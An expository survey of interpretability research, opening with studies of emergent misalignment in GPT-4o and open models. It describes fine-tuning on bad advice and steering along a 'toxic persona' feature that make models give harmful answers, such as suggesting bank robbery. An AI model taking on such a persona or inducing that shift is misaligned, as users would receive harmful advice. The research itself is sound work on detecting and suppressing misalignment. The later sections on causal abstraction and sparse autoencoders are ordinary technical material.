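A model fine-tuned on bad advice about car maintenance may tell a user who needs money quickly to rob a bank. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow fault to general misbehaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for its cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o, using a dictionary of 2.1 million features at the middle layer.

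They compared each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning:

$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\;\text{after}} - \bar f_i^{\;\text{before}}$$

The averages cover 44 prompts that tend to bring out the behaviour, such as "If you were ruler of the world, what are some things you'd do?" The researchers took the 1,000 features with the largest increases and added each one's direction to the original GPT-4o. They kept the ten that produced the most misaligned replies with at most 10% of replies incoherent.

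The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", is active on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Several of the others are active on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

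The search found something unexpected, since someone who had seen only the car advice would be unlikely to think of building a probe for sarcastic fan fiction. Wang and colleagues also say that they made faster progress with the dictionary than with simpler representation engineering. However, someone without a dictionary might have guessed part of the answer by reading a model's reasoning. When the team trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini to give bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". This approach works only for models that write out their reasoning, and only while that reasoning openly reflects how they reach their answers.

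Ordinary training is a strong alternative to editing features for repairing the model, and a developer who has good data can use it without first identifying a persona. Training on a little over a hundred examples of secure code reduced the misalignment of a model fine-tuned on insecure code to 0.1%. Training on about the same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

The features may be more useful as an early warning. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score began to rise when bad data made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code. The change in this feature also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones, though Wang and colleagues had ranked the features using nine of those misaligned models. To use the feature as a warning, we would need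 to know how often its activation rises after harmless fine-tuning on other subjects, such as writing crime novels.

They also ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, with no prompts designed to bring out the misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. A person could read 100 descriptions and become suspicious, so this is the best evidence that the method might help find a fault nobody has noticed yet. Wang and colleagues caution that this was an easy case, because the fine-tuning was short and narrow and its effects were conspicuous.

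Wang and colleagues do not claim to have explained the path. They hypothesise that the model learns many characters in pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice amplifies the ones that make bad advice more likely, which also brings out the rest of those characters' behaviour. But steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations without increasing factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the full pattern of any fine-tuned model. They suggest that an explanation may require work at the level of circuits.

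### Repeating the experiment in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis in four open models with public dictionaries. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and trained a second copy on good advice in the same field. They compared the two copies to exclude changes that come from the subject alone. They then picked 25 to 39 features per model by name from the 200 that rose most and the 200 that fell most, favouring topics such as jailbreaks, manipulation and refusal.

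The table gives the share of replies that were misaligned but coherent. For steering, the figure is the best result with at most 10% of replies incoherent.

| Model | Features that induced misalignment | Best feature | Highest after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

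The last column uses the results for the individual fields, where steering beat fine-tuning only in the two Gemma models. The paper's summary gives lower maxima for Llama and Qwen, which makes it look as if steering also beat fine-tuning in Llama.

Vetter and colleagues found that choosing features by name worked better than choosing at random. They compared their choices with 50 random features per model, drawn from the same lists of features whose activation had changed. In Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, the best coherent misalignment rate averaged 2.2 to 4.6% for the features chosen by name and at most 0.2% for the random ones. These averages exclude Gemma 3, where steering had its largest effect. The size of a feature's activation change did not predict its steering effect at all, so ranking by change alone would have been a poor way to choose features.

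Editing features also suppressed misalignment, in some cases almost completely. Amplifying a Llama feature for statements about being an assistant reduced misalignment in the medical model from 22.9% to 1.7%. In Gemma 2, amplifying a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced it from 27.5% to 1.3%. The models fine-tuned on security advice were harder to correct.

But the features that induced misalignment most strongly in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it when subtracted. Apparently, a feature can be enough to produce the behaviour without being what the fine-tuned model depends on. The success of "polite uncertainty" is similarly ambiguous. Fine-tuning may have caused harm by weakening that feature, or pushing the model towards polite hedging may mask whatever else had changed.

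Vetter and colleagues also tried to trace the features to their origin. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated a feature and found many stories about villains and domination. Training a model on a feature's top 1,000 documents raised that feature in 21 of 23 cases. But training on raw or lightly cleaned human-written documents did not reliably cause coherent misalignment. With the cleaned documents, the highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent replies 32% of the time.

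Question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents caused more misalignment. They produced up to 10.4% misalignment in Gemma 3, compared with 4.0% for pairs written from random documents at the same learning rate. This suggests that the content matters, but so does presenting it as an assistant's reply or in a language model's phrasing. A rise in a persona feature used as an early warning may therefore reflect exposure to stories about villains rather than a change in how the assistant behaves.

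### Traits and emotions

A researcher who can already name a trait may not need a dictionary to find its direction. Vetter and colleagues cite *Persona Vectors* (2025) as an example. In that paper, Chen, Arditi and colleagues start with a description of a trait such as evil or sycophancy, and a language model writes instructions that encourage or discourage it. They then compute the difference in mean activations between replies that show the trait and replies that don't. Researchers can use the resulting vector to monitor or steer the trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues use dictionary features afterwards, to split the vector into narrower parts.

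The method changes behaviour, but it can't find a trait that nobody thought to describe. It would make a good baseline for the suppression experiments above. If subtracting an "evil" vector corrected the fine-tuned models as well as the best dictionary feature did, the dictionary's contribution would be to show researchers what to look for. Both methods should get the same number of attempts, since choosing the best of 30 features and several strengths gives the dictionary an advantage.

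Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started with a different behaviour, the apparent emotional reactions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found representations of emotion concepts inside the model. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a critique of their work, counts 171 of them, including curiosity, frustration and desperation. It accepts that these representations follow the emotional tone of the conversation and causally influence what the model writes, so the study did change the model's behaviour. All of these emotions have ordinary names, so finding them was less surprising than finding sarcasm in the case of bad car advice.

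The critique disputes the claim that these representations are "functional emotions", a term that does not imply Claude feels anything. According to the critique, emotions in animals reorganise attention, the speed of decisions and motivation, whereas Claude's representations alter the output without doing this. It also notes that human emotions have variable neural signatures, while those in Claude are consistent. Decision speed is an awkward standard for a transformer, which runs the same layers for every token. The point about attention is easier to test. One could amplify "desperation", check whether attention heads attend to different parts of the prompt, and compare this with the effect of telling the model in the prompt that its situation is desperate. If the written instruction had the same effects on attention and output, it would be a simpler way to change the behaviour, but it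 would not reveal which representation mediates the change.

### Testing a feature as the cause

Steering adds the same vector at every token, at a strength chosen because it works. To find out how much of emergent misalignment a feature accounts for, one should instead return it to its normal value. A researcher could run the aligned and misaligned copies of a model on the same text and, at each token, change the misaligned copy's activation to

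$$x' = x + \left(f_i^{\text{align}} - f_i^{\text{mis}}\right) v_i$$

This undoes the change in one feature and leaves the rest of the activation alone. With $R$ for the rate of misaligned replies, the share of the behaviour that depends on the change is

$$\frac{R_{\text{mis}} - R_{\text{restored}}}{R_{\text{mis}} - R_{\text{align}}}$$

In Gemma 2, the medical model had a misalignment rate of 27.5% and its aligned copy 0%. If restoring the "polite uncertainty" feature lowered the rate to 22%, that feature would account for 20% of the effect, even though steering with it can remove almost all of the misalignment. Restoring several features together would show whether their contributions add up or one compensates for another.

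Even if the share were high, one would still need to find which earlier heads and MLPs now write more of the feature, using their direct contributions, and which later features turn it into harmful advice, since fine-tuning changed weights throughout these models. Marks and colleagues could follow such a path for verb agreement because the output was a single word. A misaligned reply has many sentences, so the measure would have to cover all of it, for example the log probability of a harmful answer minus that of a harmless answer to the same question.

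## Matching the variables of an algorithm to parts of a network

Causal abstraction starts from an account of how a network combines its features, which a list of named features doesn't provide. A researcher writes down an algorithm that would produce the behaviour, picks one of its intermediate results, and proposes where the network might hold it. The researcher then changes that result in both the algorithm and the network. If the algorithm describes the network correctly, their answers should still match, even when the change makes them wrong.

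### Testing for a carry

Take the school method for adding two-digit numbers. If the tens digits are $x_{10}$ and $y_{10}$ and the ones digits are $x_1$ and $y_1$, the steps are

$$C = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_1 + y_1 \ge 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{ones} = (x_1 + y_1) \bmod 10 \qquad \text{tens} = x_{10} + y_{10} + C$$

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that any program can be written in this form. To intervene on a variable, we set its value by hand, ignore its rule, and compute the later variables as usual.

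*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrates the test with two sums. The base input is 17 + 25. Its ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. The source input is 30 + 47, which has a carry of 0. In an interchange intervention, we run the algorithm on the base input but set the carry to its value from the source input. The ones digit is still 2, but the tens digit falls to 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the answer becomes 32.

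Suppose we think two features of the network's residual stream at the second number hold the carry. We run the network on 17 + 25 and patch in the two features' values from 30 + 47. If we are right, the network should also answer 32. An answer of 42 would mean the swap changed nothing the network uses. An answer of 37 would mean it moved the ones digits along with the carry, and 77 would mean it moved the whole sum.

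One pair of sums proves little, so researchers repeat the test on a large set $D$ of base inputs $b$ and source inputs $s$. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which network and algorithm agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\, \mathcal{N}_{F \leftarrow F(s)}(b) = \mathcal{A}_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b) \,\big]$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the algorithm, $\mathcal{N}$ the network, $V$ the variable, and $F$ the features thought to hold it. The arrows mark values taken from the source run. An IIA of 100% on every possible intervention would make the algorithm an exact abstraction of the network. For large models, researchers accept an approximate abstraction.

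A useless alignment can have a high IIA. Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 produce a carry, so two random sums have the same carry about half the time. Swapping the carry between two such sums shouldn't change the answer, so a swap that does nothing is scored as correct. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026), a study of how to locate variables, therefore includes separate scores for input pairs that change the variable and input pairs that leave it unchanged.

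The carry example is only a schematic, and Mueller and colleagues found at most faint signs of a carry variable in the language models they tested. Results are clearer in small transformers trained for arithmetic. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports that an interchange that toggles only the deciding carry in these models changes exactly the answer digit that the carry should affect. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a failed attempt to confirm a simple account of carrying by intervening on a learned subspace, and notes that this null result does not show that carry information is absent.

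### Learning where the variable lies

Swapping individual coordinates is a poor test when a network spreads a variable over several of them. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) show this with a network that computes "p and q" from two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its two hidden units are

$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

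and it answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. It is right on all four inputs. To test whether $h_1$ holds $p$, let the base be $p=0, q=1$ and the source $p=1, q=1$. With $p$ taken from the source, the algorithm answers "true". In the network, $h_1$ rises to 0.60 and $h_2$ stays at 0.94, which gives 1.54 and the answer "false". But the network obviously contains $p$, since all it did was rotate the pair $(p, q)$ by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and rotate again, the total is 1.88 and the answer is "true", as the algorithm predicts.

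Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. At a chosen layer and token, let $a_b$ and $a_s$ be the activations on the base and source inputs. DAS multiplies both by an orthogonal matrix $R$, replaces the first $k$ coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotates back:

$$a' = R^T\big[(I - M_k)\, R\, a_b + M_k\, R\, a_s\big]$$

The diagonal matrix $M_k$ has ones in its first $k$ places and zeros elsewhere. The network continues from $a'$, and gradient descent adjusts only $R$, not the network's weights, to make the network's answer match the algorithm's. With $k=1$, the formula reduces to patching the component along a single direction, which Tigges and colleagues did for sentiment.

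DAS is a supervised method in which the researcher supplies the algorithm, the pairs of inputs, and the expected answer for each pair, such as 32. A probe for the carry would need only activations labelled "carry" for 17 + 25 and "no carry" for 30 + 47, and its training would not involve the later layers. DAS runs the later layers at every training step, so it favours a direction only if swapping along it changes the answer as the algorithm predicts. In the earlier example with two correlated coordinates, a probe always subtracts the noise, whereas DAS would do so only if the later layers do. Because DAS is optimised to change the output, it may find directions that can do this but that the network doesn't normally use.

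### The first results

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a small network that compares two pairs of objects. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. With each check matched to 8 of the first layer's 16 dimensions, DAS reached an IIA of 100%, compared with 73% for the best alignment without a rotation. For an alternative algorithm that only stores the first object until the final step, DAS stayed close to the 50% expected by chance. These figures may be somewhat too high because they come from the same examples used to train the rotation.

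The other experiment used BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For example, someone who is in a taxi is in a car, but people who are not playing sitars may be playing another instrument. The algorithm checks whether the first word implies the second and reverses the answer if the sentences contain a negation. DAS again reached 100%, at layer 9. Geiger and colleagues also report nine scores for a brute-force search over groups of neurons, but these are identical to the scores in their table for the equality task, probably because of a copying error.

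Another rotation, trained to split the subspace for "the first word implies the second", divided it almost perfectly into one part for each word, with an IIA of 97 to 98%. BERT had apparently stored words such as "taxi" and "car" separately and not yet computed their relation. The original test could not have revealed this, because swapping both words changes the output exactly as swapping the relation would. In the equality network, a rotation trained to find the first object within the subspace for the result of an equality check reached an IIA of only 51%, so that network had computed the relation.

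### Scaling up to Alpaca

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca was prompted to say yes only if an item cost between, for example, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and was then given a price. It answered correctly 85% of the time. The paper compared four algorithms that would all solve the task. The table gives the highest IIA at any token and layer, and the approximate score of a random rotation.

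| Algorithm | Variable to find | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both bounds | Whether the price is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint | The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Range | The two bounds together | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Ordinary DAS requires a separate search for every possible subspace size $k$, which is impractical with 4,096 dimensions. Wu and colleagues' version, Boundless DAS, learns the size as well. For a variable that occupies the first $b$ rotated coordinates, the source contributes to coordinate $i$ with a weight of roughly

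$$m_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(i-b)/\beta}}$$

so gradient descent can adjust $b$ smoothly. During training, $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, and each weight approaches either 0 or 1. Variables that Boundless DAS found successfully took up 5 to 10% of the dimensions.

The strongest evidence is that the alignments still worked in new settings. A rotation trained on one price range had an IIA of 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on a different one. For the algorithm with both bounds, the alignment had an IIA of 0.83 both when irrelevant text preceded the instruction and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". IIA was 0.71 on prompts that Alpaca got wrong, which suggests that Alpaca often makes the same comparisons on those prompts and goes wrong later.

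Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca solves the task with two yes-or-no variables. The lower-bound algorithm is consistent with this conclusion, because it is the same algorithm with the other comparison left unspecified. The evidence against the midpoint and the range is weaker, because the search covered only tokens from the price onwards, and the bounds come earlier in the prompt. Alpaca could have computed a midpoint at those earlier tokens, and attention heads could have copied it to later ones. Wu and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a failed search doesn't prove a variable is missing, since the network may represent it nonlinearly, and that they can test only the algorithms they think of.

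### Choosing the place automatically

Even Boundless DAS must be given a layer and a token. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second transformer to choose the tokens and the subspace within a given layer of Llama3-8B. This second transformer receives a description of the variable, such as "the country of a city", and can attend to Llama's activations on both the base and source prompts. For the base "Vienna is in" and the source "I love Paris", it selects the last token of "Vienna" and the word "Paris". Copying the values in the subspace from "Paris" to "Vienna" makes Llama answer "France".

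To get a subspace that depends on the description, HyperDAS computes a vector $v$ from it and reflects a learned set of directions with the matrix

$$H = I - \frac{2\,v v^T}{v^T v}$$

A reflection preserves angles, so the directions stay perpendicular. On a test that requires changing one attribute of an entity without changing the others, HyperDAS scored 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for a version of DAS that always used the last token of the entity's name.

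Sun and colleagues worry that such a flexible method might edit the model instead of finding what is already there. They had to hide part of the base prompt from HyperDAS, because it could otherwise learn to check which attribute the prompt asks about and intervene only when a change was wanted. For cities with three-token names, the best version mostly takes the attribute from the last token of the source name but writes it to the second-to-last token of the base name. This is odd, because if a variable has one location, reading and writing should both happen there. When Sun and colleagues made HyperDAS treat the two prompts alike, the average fell to 76.9%. Almost all of the loss came from verbs, one of the five categories, and the constraint did not lower the result for cities.

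PLOT, the 2026 method by Chang and colleagues, narrows down the location before any rotation is trained. It relies on the fact that a variable and its counterpart in the network should affect the answer in the same way. In the carry example, the swap lowers the answer by 10, and it would have no effect if the source sum also needed a carry. PLOT records such changes over many pairs as a vector $u_i$ for each variable $i$ of the algorithm, and as a vector $v_j$ for each candidate location $j$ in the network. It then looks for matching weights $\Pi_{ij}$ that make

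$$\sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\, \|u_i - v_j\|^2$$

as small as possible, apart from a smoothing term. Each variable has the same total weight to distribute, so most of it goes to the locations with the most similar effects. This is an optimal transport problem, and solving it requires no gradients through the network.

Chang and colleagues tested PLOT on a small recurrent network that adds four-bit numbers one pair of bits at a time. In the run they illustrate, PLOT matched each of the three internal carries to the network's state just after it reads the bits that produce that carry. Training DAS only at the selected states gave an IIA of 99.1%, the same as searching all of them, and took 15 seconds instead of 55. On multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2-2B, combining PLOT with DAS reached 87.5% in 25 minutes, while a full search with DAS reached 89.6% in eight and a half hours. The shorter running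 time makes it practical to test more algorithms, though someone still has to propose them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) mentions newer work that tries to discover the algorithm as well.

### From locating a variable to explaining it

A subspace found by a successful search belongs to both research traditions. It has a name that a person chose in advance, like a concept direction, and a tested effect on what the network does next, like a node in a circuit. *Causal Abstraction* explains in detail how the theory behind the method can also describe activation patching, circuits, sparse autoencoders and steering in the same terms.

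But the search doesn't explain how the network computes the variable. Swapping a carry shows that later layers treat those coordinates as a carry, but not whether earlier layers added 7 and 5 and compared the sum with 10 or memorised which pairs of digits need a carry. Sometimes the algorithm doesn't specify this step either. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues use a variable for the position of the correct answer, and the rule for computing it is just a lookup table from prompts to positions.

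Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, show that much can remain to be found after DAS succeeds. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Language models represent the months in a circle, so one might expect Llama to find the answer by moving six steps around it. DAS located the starting month and the number of months to add at the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, with an IIA above 95%. After that MLP, IIA for the starting month dropped by about 80 points, while IIA for the answer month reached 100%. This suggested that the MLP alone computed February from August and six.

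Other experiments showed that the subspace held the number 14. When Feucht and colleagues patched the subspace from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt, Llama tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. Across all the month questions, Llama answered with the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. Patching from "6+8=" into a question about months produced February. So Llama adds the numbers first and converts the sum to a month in later layers. DAS had matched the subspace to the algorithm's "answer month" variable because swapping in 14 changes the final answer just as swapping in February would. The distinction between the sum and the month also helps explain Llama's errors. On month questions that Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", patching showed that it had the right sum (here 30) 63% of the time.

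To find out how Llama represents the sum, Feucht and colleagues trained probes for periodic functions of it. For a sum $n$ and a period $T$, the probes predict

$$\sin\frac{2\pi n}{T} \quad \text{and} \quad \cos\frac{2\pi n}{T}$$

which place $n$ on a circle that repeats every $T$ numbers. With $T = 10$, the sums 4, 14 and 24 share a point, so the position gives the last digit. With $T = 12$, 14 would coincide with 2, and the sum would already be February. The probes worked best for periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary decimal addition and not the calendar. Probes trained only on addition could also steer the answers about months, weekdays and hours, but Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. That is a large change to the activations, and they take it as a sign that these features may not be enough to override everything else that affects the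 answer.

They then looked inside the MLP and identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18, that are involved in all four tasks. The neurons fall into one group per period. Each neuron's activity rises and falls with the sum at its group's period, and its output vector points into the plane of the matching circle. These findings come much closer to explaining how the network adds, and they required analyzing individual neurons, which DAS does not do.

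## Whether dictionary features isolate known causal variables

DAS learns a new subspace for each variable and needs labelled pairs of inputs. A sparse autoencoder supplies its features before anyone has chosen a variable. If known variables turned out to match small groups of these features, researchers could reasonably hope that other groups match variables nobody has thought of. They can check the known cases with interchange interventions that swap dictionary features instead of a learned subspace.

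### Learning which features to swap

Let $x_b$ and $x_s$ be the activations on a base input and a source input. A mask gives each dictionary feature a number $m_i$, which is 1 if the feature takes its value from the source and 0 if it keeps its value from the base. The swapped activation is

$$x' = x_b + \sum_i m_i\,\big(f_i(x_s) - f_i(x_b)\big)\,v_i$$

Training works as in DAS, except that gradient descent adjusts the mask instead of a rotation. As in Boundless DAS, the mask's weights can lie between 0 and 1 at first and gradually settle at 0 or 1. The same procedure works on the raw dimensions of the residual stream, with the coordinate axes in place of the feature directions.

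Multiple-choice questions illustrate what a good mask must do. Mueller and colleagues suppose that a model first works out the position of the correct option and then looks up the letter at that position. Say the options in the base question are labelled A, B, C and D, and the fourth is correct. In the source question they are labelled Q, R, S and T, and the second is correct. Without a swap, the model answers D. If the selected features hold only the position, the swap should produce B, the second letter of the base question. An answer of R would mean that the features also carried the letter.

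The source questions in the test differ from the base question in the position of the answer, in the letters, or in both. When the test targets the position variable, a mask that swaps nothing gives the right answer only if the letters alone differ, so the baseline score for that variable is about a third rather than zero.

### Results from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB, the benchmark that supplied the carry example, is the broadest comparison of this kind. One half compares ways of finding circuits, and attribution patching with averaged gradients did best there overall. The other half compares ways of locating variables. Its tasks are two-digit addition, simple questions about the colours of objects, school science questions, facts about cities, and completing a sentence with the right one of two names. The models are Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small.

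Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with masks over raw dimensions, principal components and dictionary features, and with swapping the whole activation. The dictionaries came from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, so only Gemma and Llama have dictionary results. The masks over dictionary features follow an approach that Chaudhary and Geiger used on GPT-2 Small in 2024. At each layer, Mueller and colleagues tried a few token positions, such as the last token of the prompt or the letter of the correct option, and kept the best one. They excluded inputs that the model got wrong without any swap.

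The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable and model | DAS | Raw dimensions | Dictionary features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, colours, Llama | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Answer position, colours, Gemma | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Answer position, science, Llama | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
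| Answer position, science, Gemma | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| Continent of a city, Llama | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Continent of a city, Gemma | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Country of a city, Llama | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Country of a city, Gemma | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Carry, Llama | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
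| Carry, Gemma | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

The benchmark has 16 comparisons between dictionary features and raw dimensions, including those for variables left out of the table. The dictionary features had the lower average in all 16. In the best layer, they led in three comparisons, all in Gemma and each by one point. The continent variable in Gemma is hardly an exception to the dictionaries' poor results, though Mueller and colleagues call it one on their project page, because the lead is only one point in one layer.

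Mueller and colleagues also write that masks over dictionary features did worse than every other method except swapping the whole activation. But in their results, principal components had a lower average score than dictionary features for all six combinations of city attribute and model, and for the answer letter in the colour questions.

Mueller and colleagues judge every result for the carry in Gemma to be at chance. They think Llama did a little better because it reads a number such as 25 as one token, whereas Gemma reads each digit separately. It is also possible that neither model computes a carry. A low score would then be correct and would not be evidence against any method.

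### Changing a city's country and nothing else

The city facts come from RAVEL (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models), a 2024 dataset. The base prompt might be "The city of Paris is located in the country of" and the source prompt the same sentence about Tokyo. Replacing the base prompt's country variable with the source prompt's should make the model answer "Japan". If the base prompt asks for the language or continent of Paris, the same swap should not change the answer.

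In MIB's version, half of the base prompts ask about the attribute to be swapped. A mask that swaps nothing scores about 50%, because it is wrong on that half and right on the other. A mask that transfers everything about Tokyo also scores about 50%, because it gets the country right and the other attributes wrong. Dictionary features reached 64% for the continent in Gemma, which is a modest success. That is a little over a quarter of the way from 50% to 100%, while DAS got halfway. For the country, dictionary features averaged 49 to 50%, no better than leaving the activation alone. DAS averaged only 57 to 58%, so the country is evidently difficult to isolate with any of these methods.

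SAEBench, the set of standard tests for autoencoders, includes a RAVEL test with learned masks. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, used it to select country features in the middle of Gemma 2 2B. They tried three kinds of dictionary, each with about 65,000 features:

| Dictionary | Features selected for "country" | Share of the dictionary | Selected and active in at least 8 contexts |
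|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 12,900 | 20% | 7,715 |
| TopK | 2,828 | 4% | 1,167 |
| Matryoshka | 3,654 | 6% | 1,750 |

The numbers in the last column are more meaningful, since a feature that is almost never active can't contribute much to the swap. The lists of features are still far too long to read. Someone who wanted to know how Gemma represents a city's country would get more than a thousand features, even from the dictionary that uses the fewest. Mueller and colleagues also didn't penalize the number of features in their masks, so their scores measure how well a variable can be separated using any number of features. That is a generous test for a method whose appeal is short, readable lists.

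### Newer entries

The BlackboxNLP workshop opened the benchmark to outside teams in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team entered the half on causal variables. That team submitted two extensions of DAS, and nobody submitted a feature dictionary. One extension passes the rotated activation through a nonlinear function that limits its values, and the other adds a small neural network during training.

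Both extensions helped considerably with cities. In Llama's best layer, the simpler one scored 79% for country, compared with 64% for ordinary DAS and 57% for dictionary features. It raised the score for continent from 83% to 89% and for language from 70% to 79%. The gains on multiple-choice questions were smaller, and there was no gain for the carry, where the score in the best layer was 65%, the same as for DAS.

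These entries widen the gap between dictionaries and supervised methods, and show that ordinary DAS can be improved on. The added network is switched off after training, so at least part of the improvement may come from finding a better subspace of the usual kind. Arad and colleagues ask for more controls because such a flexible method, like HyperDAS, may create the variable it is meant to find.

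### How a dictionary can miss a variable

The brackets in the first table contain a clue. For the answer position, the best layer for dictionary features was worse than the best layer for the whole activation in all four rows. This looks impossible, since a mask could simply select every feature. But selecting every feature does not swap the whole activation. Write $\hat{x}$ for the autoencoder's reconstruction and $\varepsilon$ for its error, so that $x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon$. With every $m_i$ equal to 1, the formula gives

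$$x' = x_b + \hat{x}_s - \hat{x}_b = \hat{x}_s + \varepsilon_b$$

The intervention takes the reconstruction from the source but keeps the reconstruction error from the base. If part of the answer position lies in the error, no mask over features can move it, and the network receives a mixture of two positions. A mask over raw dimensions has no reconstruction error. This error probably doesn't explain everything, because the mask may also have trained badly, but it limits what even a well-trained mask can do.

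Feature splitting can prevent a dictionary from isolating a variable even when its reconstruction is perfect. A small dictionary may have one feature for European cities, while a larger one may have separate features for Paris, Lyon and Vienna. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for each city and nothing more general. The Paris feature's direction then combines France, Europe and the French language. A mask has to swap all of that direction or none of it, and both choices score about 50% on RAVEL. Every feature in this hypothetical dictionary has an accurate name, and the dictionary contains all the information about countries, but it cannot isolate the country. DAS can, because it can swap only part of the Paris direction.

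Something similar may happen with answer positions. In ordinary text the third option is nearly always labelled C, so an autoencoder gains little from learning separate features for "third" and "C". The benchmark separates position from letter by labelling the options with random letters. DAS and the masks are trained on such examples, but the dictionary probably seldom was. This would fit the large gap for the position variable, though nobody has tested it.

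In feature absorption, a general feature exists but has exceptions. Suppose the activation on "Paris" is $e + p$, where $e$ stands for being in Europe and $p$ for everything specific to Paris, and the two are perpendicular and of length one. A dictionary with a feature for each would need both at strength 1:

$$e + p = 1 \cdot e + 1 \cdot p \qquad \text{total activation } 2$$

A single merged feature does the same job more cheaply:

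$$e + p = \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{e+p}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad \text{total activation } 1.41$$

Training penalises total activation, so it favours the merged feature. The dictionary keeps the Europe feature for other cities, but that feature is now inactive on "Paris". Swapping its value between the Paris and Tokyo runs changes nothing, because the value is zero in both. The description "European cities" would look right to anyone reading the texts that activate the feature, because those texts don't include the missing cases.

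Some variables also need several features at once. Llama's sum of two numbers lies on circles, and a dictionary might cover a circle with two features, one for each axis. If the base sum is 12 and the source sum is 15, a mask that takes only the horizontal coordinate from the source on the last-digit circle puts the point at about 136 degrees. That angle stands for a last digit of roughly 4, which matches neither sum. Hoang and colleagues mention other work in which dictionaries cover such curved shapes with many features, each covering a small region. A mask then has to include the whole set to move a value reliably from one region to another.

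### What single features do to the output

Three studies from 2026 examine this problem at the level of individual features. Features that respond to a single word are the easiest to check because it is clear what they should affect. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, deleted such features at every layer in seven model-dictionary pairs. Deletion lowered the logit of the feature's own word in 178 of 208 layers, a statistically reliable result.

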